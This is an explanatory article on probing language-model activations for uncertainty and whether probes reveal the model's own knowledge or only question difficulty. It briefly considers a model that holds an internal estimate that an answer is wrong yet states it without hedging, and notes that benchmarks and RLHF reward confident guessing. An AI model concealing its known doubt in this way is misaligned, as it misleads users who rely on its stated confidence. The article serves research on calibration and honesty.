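# Uncertainty that can be decoded from a language model's activations and uncertainty the model uses when it answers

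## Background: how a model produces an answer and how its internal states are read

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text comes next. As it runs, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, that users don't see. Researchers can record these activations and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the model's answer will be right. Probes often work, and they flag wrong answers even when the wording expresses no doubt, but what their success shows about the model is less clear than it may seem.

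Suppose someone asks a model for the birth year of an obscure person, and the model answers "1874" without hedging. The output probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the tokens (pieces of text) in its answer, is 0.30. A probe that reads the model's internal numbers puts the chance that the answer is correct at 0.12. The answer is wrong. Real models make similar mistakes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

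The invented case has three possible explanations. It may be a sincere error, in which the processing that selects the answer's tokens (the answering computation) used an estimate that favoured 1874, and the output matched that estimate. It may be a misreport, in which the model had an estimate that the answer was probably wrong and could have expressed it, but answered "1874" without qualification. Or the model may have had no such estimate. In that case, its activations contained separate pieces of relevant information, such as how rare the name is, and only the probe, which researchers had trained on thousands of marked answers, combined them. The 0.30, the 0.12 and the wrong year are consistent with all three explanations. Telling them apart requires knowing where the two figures come from.

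### From question to answer

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions but not later ones, and a multilayer perceptron then transforms the vector at each position. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation.

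Layers do not replace the vector they receive. Each one adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as the sum of the original token vector and everything the previous layers have written:

x_L = x_0 + o_1 + o_2 + … + o_L

Here x_0 is the token's starting vector and o_1 to o_L are the outputs of the L layers. The total has hundreds of numbers in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer removes it, so an activation at layer 20 can contain information that no later layer uses.

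After its last layer, the model multiplies the final activation x by a fixed matrix U, the unembedding, to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. In the notation of *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), P = softmax(xU). A token whose score is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

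Suppose the model splits "1874" into "187" and "4". If "187" gets a probability of 0.50, and "4" gets 0.60 once "187" is in place, the whole answer has a probability of 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30, which is the output probability in the running example. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the token probabilities, which would give 0.55 here. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that such choices affect the measured confidence.

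The remaining 0.70 of the probability went to other years and other wordings, which the text doesn't show. A rule that always picks the most likely token prints "1874" at a probability of 0.30, if no other token is more likely, just as it would at 0.99. The answer's matter-of-fact tone is therefore weak evidence about what is happening inside the model, because the procedure produces that tone unless the model has learned to hedge.

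### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat assistants. It usually combines supervised fine-tuning on example responses with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for responses that people prefer.

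Pretraining and post-training both affect how a model answers questions about obscure birth years. No pattern links a name to a date, so a base model knows the date only if it learned it in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that its error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20 percent of them wrong. Post-training could teach the model to decline instead, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 0.30 chance of being right therefore scores 0.30 points on average and a refusal scores zero, so developers who optimise for these benchmarks reward guessing.

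### What a linear probe computes

A linear probe takes one activation h and computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, b shifts the total, and σ maps the shifted total to a value between 0 and 1. A shifted total of 0 gives 0.50, and −2 gives 0.12, the probe's figure in the running example. One can also picture w as a direction in activation space, where the probe measures how far along it an activation lies.

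To train the probe, researchers ask the model many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and save the activation at a chosen layer and token. They then fit w and b so that p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The model itself does not change. Because the marks come from an answer key outside the model, the probe is trained on information about correctness that the model may never have been trained on.

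Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used an even simpler method. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly, averaged those for questions it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as w. As few as 160 trivia questions gave a direction that worked well. Another of their question sets, 16,000 questions asking for a notable person's year of birth, closely resembles the invented case.

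A probe has to be tested on questions it was not trained on. An activation contains many numbers, and with fewer training questions than that, a linear rule can usually sort the training set perfectly even when the right-or-wrong labels are random. A perfect training score is therefore not evidence that the probe has found a real signal. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used 10,000 trivia questions only to choose the layer. They split the rest into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth. They then tested the same direction on other question sets, including one on birth years. This is a harder test because a probe can rely on quirks of its training questions.

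### AUROC and calibration

Scores like 0.12 can be judged in two ways. The first is how well they rank correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe gives 0.80 and 0.50 to two correct answers, and 0.60 and 0.12 to two wrong ones. It orders three of the four pairs of correct and wrong answers properly but misorders 0.50 and 0.60, so its AUROC is 0.75. The probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted whether a program would pass its tests before the model had written any code. Its AUROC was 0.881 on held-out tasks. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, which is a more useful baseline than 0.5.

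A score should also be calibrated, meaning that among answers with a score of q, a fraction q are right. Kalai and colleagues use the old comparison with a weather forecaster: it should rain on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. Likewise, of a hundred answers with an output probability of 0.30, thirty should be right. If only ten are right, the score is overconfident by 0.20. Researchers average such gaps over bands of scores to get the expected calibration error, which is 0 for perfect calibration.

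A score can be well calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. Halving every score in the four-answer example leaves the AUROC at 0.75 but changes the probabilities the scores express. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the opposite extreme, a model that gives every answer a score of 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify which answers are wrong.

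Two well-calibrated scores can also disagree about the same answer. Suppose a hundred answers each have an output probability of 0.30, and thirty are right. A probe gives fifty of them 0.12, and six of those are right. It gives the other fifty 0.48, and twenty-four of those are right. Both scores are perfectly calibrated here, but the probe sorts the answers more finely. So the gap between 0.30 and 0.12 in the running example does not show that either figure is wrong, much less that the model had the lower estimate and did not report it.

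Calibration also depends on the kind of model. Base models tend to have well-calibrated output probabilities, and post-training tends to make them less calibrated. Tan and colleagues found this on free-form trivia questions in all three model families they tried. When the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored the answers that the tuned version had written, the expected calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.03. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) lists as one cause that the reward models in RLHF often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. This miscalibration may be easy to correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that a single adjustment of temperature, a constant that divides all the scores before the softmax, made their RLHF models fairly well calibrated on several tests.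 Still, if the model that answered "1874" is instruction-tuned, its probability of 0.30 may mean that the answer has a much lower than 30 percent chance of being right.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) recounts how probing research flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain, but cautions that care is needed in drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone. To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activations and observe the output.

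Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used it to make models' answers more truthful. Patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. For example, a model completing "The Colosseum is in" may answer "Paris" after it receives an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". Ablation removes an activation or a component by setting it to zero or to its average. What researchers can conclude from a changed output depends on how they made the change.

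### Doubting an answer and knowing the right one

Information that "1874" is doubtful doesn't identify the right year, though talk of what a model "knows" tends to blur this distinction. The probe gives 1874 a 0.12 probability of being correct, which leaves 0.88 for all other years combined. If that is spread evenly over eighty plausible years, each gets about 0.011, so 1874 is still the best guess by a wide margin. A model that acted on the probe's estimate could hedge or decline to answer, but it could not use the estimate to name a better year.

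The token at which a probe reads activations partly determines what it can predict. The probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read the last token of the question, before the model has produced an answer, so they give one number per question and cannot compare candidate answers such as 1869 and 1874. Kadavath and colleagues call this kind of forecast P(IK), for "I know". A probe that reads the activation after a candidate answer can score each candidate separately. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the signal of correctness was strongest at the tokens that contain the answer.

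Even so, a probe that separates true answers from false ones across many questions may only be detecting when the model is uncertain. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to earlier probing work in *Inside-Out* and use a stricter test. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the true answer if it was missing, and checked whether a probe ranked the right answers above the wrong ones for that question. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" an output probability of 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" a probability near zero, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, with a score of 0.465, and gave "BMW" 0.024.

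That is evidence that the model has information about which answer is right, at least among the listed candidates, though it took a trained probe to extract it. The invented case provides no such evidence, because its 0.12 concerns only "1874" and the model may not contain the true year at all.

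## Uncertainty that can be decoded from activations

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tried two ways of getting a language model to estimate whether it could answer a question correctly. For P(True), they asked the model in words whether an answer it had given was correct. For P(IK), they trained the model to output its estimate as a number before answering. Their models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, and nearly all were base models. Later researchers mostly left the model unchanged and trained a separate classifier on its activations.

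### Asking the model whether its answer is true

To measure P(True), the researchers first have the model answer the question. In a separate run, they show it the question with that answer as a "proposed answer" and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to option A. In the invented case of the obscure person's birth year, the second prompt would contain the question and the proposed answer "1874".

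The method needs no outside classifier, so whatever information P(True) reflects has reached the model's output. But that output answers a different question, which was asked after the model had produced "1874". Kadavath and colleagues also note that a language model usually has no explicit way to tell whether it wrote the text in its prompt.

With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 0.5 for typical answers and poorly calibrated. Twenty examples made it reasonably well calibrated but did less to help it rank right answers above wrong ones. The 52-billion-parameter model's answers were far more likely to be right when it gave them a P(True) above 0.5 than in general. For short answers, showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped.

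Models of every size sorted their own answers into right and wrong less accurately than they sorted answers from smaller models. One likely reason is that a model gave its own wrong answers a fair amount of probability in the first place. Orgad and colleagues later tested P(True) on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. Its AUROC was at best 0.74 for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and 0.73 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, and it stayed below 0.70 for the base versions.

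### Training a model to forecast its own success

P(IK) concerns the question alone. For each question, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers at a temperature of 1, which means that the software drew each token according to the model's probabilities instead of always taking the likeliest one. They then marked each answer right or wrong. Suppose 20 of the 30 are right. The training set receives 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 copies with the label "I don't know". For a forecast p, the total training penalty is

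L(p) = −20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p).

The penalty is smallest where 20/p = 10/(1 − p), which gives p = 2/3. It is 19.1 there and 25.1 at p = 0.9. So the copies are a convenient way to teach the model what share of its answers were right.

That share is not quite the same as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with a counterexample in which a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked integers at random from that range would be right about three times in four, so the label would be about 0.75 even if the model had no information about which numbers are composite.

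To produce the forecast, they added an output head, a small extra layer that turns the activation at the last token of the question into a number between 0 and 1, and fine-tuned the whole model along with it. P(IK) is therefore not a probe of a frozen model, although later discussions often group it with probes. A probe can only use what the activations already contain, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights throughout the network. The head therefore reads different activations from the ones that produced the 30 answers, and the fine-tuned model may compute something that the original did not. The results show how well a model can learn to forecast its own success, but they are weaker evidence about what its activations contained before fine-tuning.

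After training on trivia alone, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. The researchers then tested it on other tasks, and repeated the tests after training it on four tasks together. For these figures, they counted a question as known if more than half of its 30 answers were right.

| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
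|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (supplying a missing word in a passage) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

GSM8K was in neither training set, so the rise in its score from 0.624 to 0.752 suggests that varied training helps on an unfamiliar task. The high arithmetic score after trivia training is less impressive than it looks because the sums range from one digit to five, and the length of the numbers alone may reveal much of the difficulty. Calibration carried over worse than ranking. Forecasts on new tasks were mostly too low, and on LAMBADA they were low for nearly every question.

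The forecasts also changed with information in the prompt. Asked "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the 52-billion-parameter model gave itself an 18 percent chance of success. With a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the forecast rose to 78 percent, although P(IK) training had used only questions without added context. Partial solutions to GSM8K problems also raised the forecast, and longer ones raised it more. Hints from other problems lowered it, so extra text alone does not explain the rise. Hints with faulty reasoning produced lower forecasts than good hints but still misled the model to some extent.

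So P(IK) is more than a memorised list of hard topics. It could still mostly estimate how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues examined this possibility by cross-testing the forecasts of two models, with mixed results.

### Classifiers on frozen models

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) left the language model unchanged and trained a separate classifier to label statements true or false from the model's activations. They assembled 6,084 short statements on six topics, including cities, companies and chemical elements. A true statement might give hydrogen's atomic number as 1, and its false counterpart would use another element's number. They fed each statement to the language model and gave the classifier the activation at the last token. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it could learn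 more complicated rules than a linear probe.

The classifier was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it could not rely on facts or wording peculiar to the test topic. Half the statements were true, so guessing would score 50 percent. Average accuracy was 71 percent for OPT-6.7b, an early open model from Facebook, and 83 percent for Llama 2 7B, using the best layer for each model. Accuracy varied widely by topic. For Llama 2, it was 92 percent on cities and 69 percent on chemical elements.

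Two controls make these results more convincing. The same kind of classifier was only 54 percent accurate when it used representations of the statements from BERT, an older language model. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels, the classifier's accuracy on its training data fell from 86.4 to 62.5 percent, so the original classifier had not simply memorised its examples.

However, these statements came from the researchers, and the model only read them. Predicting a model's own errors is a harder test. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b write 245 factual sentences, of which human judges marked 48.6 percent as true. At the best layer, the classifier got 64 percent of these right, or 71 percent after the researchers used some of the sentences to choose a better cut-off. GPT-4, a stronger model that was given only the text and not OPT's activations, got 84 percent right.

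Azaria and Mitchell's title refers to lying, but their experiment doesn't show that OPT represented a statement as false while writing it. OPT wrote each sentence one token at a time, and the classifier read the activation after the sentence was complete. Azaria and Mitchell explain how a falsehood can arise partway through a sentence. Once a model has written "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain, and GPT-4 completed the sentence by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, when it is one of the two largest. A classifier may be able to detect the error in the finished sentence even if nothing in the activations marked it as an error when the model chose "smallest".

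### Where the probe reads

Orgad and colleagues studied free-form answers, often in full sentences, from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used ten question sets, with 10,000 training and 10,000 test questions where a set was large enough. They trained linear probes on the frozen models and left out cases where the model declined to answer.

Earlier probes mostly read the last token of the question or of the response. Orgad and colleagues instead probed the tokens of the answer itself. In a response that begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford", and the words after it don't affect whether the response is right. When simple text matching could not find the answer, they used a second language model to find it.

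For the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the end of the response and 0.85 at the last token of the exact answer. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, it reached 0.77, 0.81 and 0.83. Probing at the last token of the answer instead of the end of the response therefore raised the AUROC by 0.14 for Mistral and 0.02 for Llama. The gain probably depends on how much text a model tends to write after its answer.

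More recent measurements also show that probes do better after the model has answered. *HARISSA* (2026) presents a method for running small models on a user's own device. Its probe scored 0.83 after the answer and 0.63 before it on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 0.92 and 0.81 on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The comparison is uneven because the model had been fine-tuned to predict correctness at the later position. As with P(IK), these figures come from a model trained to predict its own errors.

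### What activations add to the output probability

A probe is only interesting if it does better than a score computed from the output. The probability of a whole sentence is a weak baseline because it depends heavily on the sentence's length and how common its words are. In an example from Azaria and Mitchell, OPT gave the true statement "H2O is water, which is essential for humans" a probability about 400,000 times lower than it gave the false statement "Humans don't need water". Their classifier scored the true statement 0.90 and the false one 0.03.

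Orgad and colleagues used a stronger baseline, which was the lowest score the model gave to any token of the exact answer, either before or after the softmax. The table gives the AUROC of the better version for each model on TriviaQA.

| Model | Probe at the exact answer | Lowest token score in the exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.85 | 0.75 |
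| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.83 | 0.79 |

On trivia, the probes of the base models did no better than the output score. The probes of the instruction-tuned models did better, because the output score was worse for those models while the probe's AUROC barely changed. This would be expected if post-training distorts output probabilities but leaves the information in the activations mostly intact. However, it isn't a clean test of that idea, because the two versions of each model received different prompts and made different mistakes. On mathematics problems, the probes of the base models did outperform the output score, with an AUROC of 0.96 for both models, against 0.84 and 0.78.

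Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, made a broader comparison on more recent models, including Qwen-3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They trained linear probes on 19 kinds of signal, some from inside the model and some from its output, and tested them on seven question sets. A probe on the last activation of the response averaged an AUROC of 0.82. A probe on the ten highest token probabilities averaged 0.75, and one on the average top probability only 0.57. The difference between the two output scores was thus larger than the difference between the better one and the activations. Averages over the whole response may do poorly because some question sets require a fixed phrase before the answer, and the tokens of that phrase contain little information about correctness.

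In the same study, probes performed satisfactorily after training on 128 to 256 marked answers, and larger neural networks did little better than linear probes when they read the activations directly. The quality of the marking mattered more. On one set of science questions, an automatic marker that counts overlapping words matched a human's marks on only 55 percent of answers, while a language model matched them on 94 percent. Probes trained on the language model's labels did best, so some of the weaker results in this literature may be due to bad labels rather than information missing from the activations.

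Another output score is entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. High entropy signals a guess on trivia questions, but Kadavath and colleagues found that it became less useful on programming tasks as models grew, because the larger models wrote many different correct programs.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a probe with the entropy of the first answer token in a LLaMA, a Gemma and a Qwen model. Entropy was better at separating uncertain errors from confident ones, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87 against 0.59 to 0.71 for the probe, although the difference was statistically significant only for LLaMA and Gemma. When the comparison included questions that the model declined to answer, the probe's AUROC was higher in all three models, by 0.09 to 0.37, and entropy was close to chance or below it in LLaMA and Gemma.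 Entropy may fail there because a model can put nearly all the probability on one opening word when it begins a refusal.

Orgad and colleagues found a related weakness in probes. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, sorted the questions by the pattern of the answers, and trained a probe to recognise each pattern from the activations of a single response. Questions that drew more than ten different answers were easy to recognise, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. The signal was weakest, at 0.59 to 0.67, for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, which are the clearest cases of confident error. However, recognising this kind of question among all others is a different task from recognising that an answer is wrong.

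*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which examined models that pass their activations through the same layers several times, used the strictest baseline. It combined the length of the answer, the probabilities of its tokens and the difficulty of the question. Early in the models' reasoning, activations added little to that baseline when the test compared answers to different questions, but they still helped to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. An AUROC computed across many questions can therefore overstate how much a probe has learned about any particular answer.

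### Moving a probe to another task

P(IK) lost much of its accuracy when Kadavath and colleagues moved it from trivia to LAMBADA or GSM8K. Probes of frozen models have the same problem. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten question sets and tested it on the other nine. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but this overstates how well the probes transferred, because the measure also counted a probe as successful if it consistently ranked answers backwards. An AUROC of 0.3, for example, became 0.7.

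Orgad and colleagues then subtracted the AUROC of their best output score from that of the probes, and most of the probes' apparent success at transferring between tasks disappeared. A probe trained on one task rarely did better on another than the model's token scores, which need no training. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions or different sets of common-sense reasoning questions. Probes trained on trivia also worked on mathematics, but not the other way round, and Orgad and colleagues had no explanation for this. They concluded that a model has several signals of correctness, each tied to a kind of skill, rather than one that covers everything.

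Srey and colleagues measured how well probes transfer between kinds of questions in Qwen-3-8B. They grouped their seven question sets into short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. A probe on the last activation had an AUROC of 0.79 when they trained it on one set and tested it on another from the same group, but only 0.60 across groups. A more compact signal, which combines the output's entropy with two measures of how much the activations differ from layer to layer, reached 0.76 within a group and 0.75 across groups. A probe with so few inputs is less able to fit the peculiarities of its training questions. However, the ranking of the compact signals changed considerably when the researchers repeated the test on Gemma-3-12B.

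A developer would want a probe that works on ordinary long answers, but marked examples of these take a lot of work to produce. Srey and colleagues therefore pretrained probes on about 7,000 short answers pooled from all seven sets, then applied them without further training to individual factual claims in longer texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. The next table gives the average AUROC over eight subject areas.

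| Model that wrote the text | Pretrained probe on the last activation | Best pretrained probe | Output entropy, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The best pretrained probes did about as well as entropy, and the plain activation probe did not do much better than guessing. The test was hard because the subject, the format and the marking method all changed at once. Srey and colleagues recommend pretrained probes as a starting point that developers can improve with examples from their own setting.

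They also probed the activations of a different model from the one that wrote the text. When Qwen3-4B processed claims written by Qwen3-8B, the best pretrained probe on Qwen3-4B's activations had an average AUROC of 0.69, the same as the best probe on Qwen3-8B's own activations. So, at least for claims in long texts, much of what these probes detect is available to any model that reads the claim.

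The experiments show that researchers can predict a model's errors from its activations, within a task, to a useful but limited degree. On factual questions similar to those they were trained on, probes typically reach an AUROC of about 0.8 to 0.85, and on some mathematics sets more than 0.9. An AUROC of 0.82 means that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one 18% of the time. The probe's score of 0.12 for "1874" would therefore deserve some weight if the probe had been trained on questions about birth years, and much less if it had been trained on multiple-choice questions.

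## The model's own uncertainty or the difficulty of the question

An outsider could have doubted "1874" without looking inside the model. The name is obscure, the question asks for an exact year, and anyone with a record of the model's past mistakes would expect it to do badly on such questions. A probe trained on thousands of marked answers has learned from such a record. Its score of 0.12 may therefore be a prediction based on features of the question that the activations happen to encode. Or it may reflect something that happened inside this particular model, such as a failed attempt to retrieve the date. The probe would have a good AUROC on an ordinary test set in either case.

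### Why decodable information is cheap

A trained model's weights no longer change, so its activations h are a function of the text x that it has read. Let Y stand for whether its answer is right. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that

I(h; Y) ≤ I(x; Y),

where I(h; Y) is how much h tells an ideal reader about Y on average, and I(x; Y) is the same for x. Computing h from x can lose information about Y but cannot add any. The weights do contribute something, namely the facts the model learned in training, but an ideal reader who knew the weights could simply run the model on the question. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) pointed out the awkward consequence for probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*: a network's representation of a sentence cannot contain more information about its grammar than the sentence itself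 does. The same goes for correctness. In this strict sense the question about the birth year already contains whatever the activations at layer 20 contain, so finding the information at layer 20 is no discovery.

What a probe measures is how easily a reader of limited ability can get the information out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made this precise in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. One chooses a family V of allowed predictors, for example all linear probes. The V-information that h provides about Y is then

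I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h).

Here H_V(Y | h) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can reach when it receives h, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without h. The penalty for each answer is −ln of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. In the earlier example, thirty of a hundred answers are right. Without h, the best policy is to predict 0.30 every time, which gives an average penalty of 0.61. The probe that assigns fifty answers a 0.12 probability of being right and the other fifty a 0.48 probability has an average penalty of 0.53. If no linear probe does better, the activations provide 0.08 nats of usable information per answer, where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.

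Processing can increase usable information but not ordinary information. Decrypting a message, for example, makes it readable without adding anything to it. So if a linear probe does better on activations than a similar classifier does on the raw words, the model has processed the question in some useful way, though it may only have registered that a name is rare.

A probe's accuracy can reflect what the probe learned in training as well as what the network represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to check for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on a real task, such as labelling each word in a sentence as a noun or a verb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict a label assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary. The network had not learned these random labels, so a probe could predict them only by memorising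 which word had which. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels. On ELMo, an early language model, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at identifying parts of speech than probes on the second, but the second layer's probes were much more selective.

For correctness, the nearest equivalent is to shuffle the right-or-wrong labels and retrain the probe. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin trained probes on shuffled labels to pick the best of several answers. They succeeded 33 to 42 percent of the time, although chance was 28 percent, and Kirin has not found out why. Even when probes trained on shuffled labels do no better than chance, the original probe may be detecting only difficulty, because shuffling removes the link between difficulty and correctness along with every other pattern.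 Checking for this requires a predictor that is given the question but has no access to the model.

### What the question alone gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, built such a predictor from sBERT, a network that turns a sentence into a vector summarising its meaning. With 22.7 million parameters, sBERT is far too small to contain much trivia. They trained a classifier on its vectors to predict whether the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, which is about 350 times larger, would answer a question correctly. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six question sets, even though it received nothing from Llama's activations.

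Seo and colleagues traced part of this success to quirks of the question sets. Some sets include yes-or-no questions, which a guesser gets right half the time. Some cover subjects in which Llama's accuracy varies widely. Some answer keys are also faulty. One lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so it marks "mathematics" as an error, although he was a mathematician too. The researchers then took training and test questions from different domains of ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions. The outsider's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58, and the AUROC of a probe on Llama's own activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70.

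The probe's lead over sBERT therefore grew from 0.06 to 0.13 even as the probe's score dropped, and Seo and colleagues treat this lead as a measure of self-awareness. That seems generous, because sBERT is a tiny sentence encoder and therefore a weak baseline. The lead includes anything about the question that Llama encodes and sBERT misses, such as which names are famous. A model similar in size to Llama would be a fairer comparison.

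### Crossing two models

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model's forecasts reflect its own knowledge or the difficulty of the question, using two 12-billion-parameter models of identical design. They pretrained model A on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and model B on a single pass plus a larger amount of lower-quality web text, so the two learned somewhat different facts. They then trained each model to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, for trivia questions. The models got many of the same questions right and wrong, so the informative test questions were the 650 that only model A got right and the 826 that only model B got right.

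| Test questions | Model A's mean forecast | Model B's mean forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The 650 that A alone answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| The 826 that B alone answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher forecasts on the questions that it alone got right than on those that only the other model got right, by 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. If the forecasts measured only general difficulty, both models would give higher forecasts on the same set of questions. The differences are evidence that the forecasts contain information specific to each model, but only a little, since a forecaster that could tell exactly which model would succeed would show a difference of 1. Both models also gave themselves less than an even chance on the questions that they alone got right.

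Even those six points may not come from the model inspecting its own state. Each model had trained on its own record, and might have learned from it that it does well on films and badly on sport. An outsider could have learned the same thing from that record. In a second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned each model twice, once on its own record of right and wrong answers and once on the other's. For predicting A's successes, the AUROC was 0.863 whichever model they started from. For predicting B's, it was 0.872 starting from B and 0.846 starting from A. So only B had an advantage in predicting itself, and it was modest. The results were similar when they looked only at questions on which the models differed.

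The effect is no easier to see in larger and newer models. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each to predict which questions it and the other model would get right on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Given only the questions, the two models predicted Qwen's successes about equally well. They also predicted Llama's about equally well.

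Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that such comparisons hide a real difference because models agree so often. In their data, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions, so a probe that predicts whether Llama will answer correctly is usually right about Qwen too. They trained linear probes on the last token of the question in three frozen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and repeated the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model. On complete test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage over another model's. When the researchers scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, each model's own activations did better on TriviaQA than the best other model's, by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. On mathematics they gave no advantage,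 and on one set of school problems the other models' activations usually did better.

The absolute scores are low. Ashuach and colleagues also express each gain as a share of the distance between the rival's AUROC and a perfect 1. For Gemma 2 9B, which had the largest gain on TriviaQA, the two figures imply that the rival's activations scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53, or roughly 0.56 at the best layer. The test also slightly favors the target's own activations. On these questions the rival fails exactly where the target succeeds, so any trace of the rival's own recall suggests the wrong label, which widens the gap. But this bias could arise only if models' activations did contain something specific to each model.

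The location of the advantage is more persuasive than its size. It was absent in the early layers, emerged from about layer 10 to 15, and grew with depth. Ashuach and colleagues take this as a sign of memory retrieval, which would also explain why there was no advantage in mathematics, where difficulty depends mostly on the problem rather than on the model.

### Forecasting one's own behaviour

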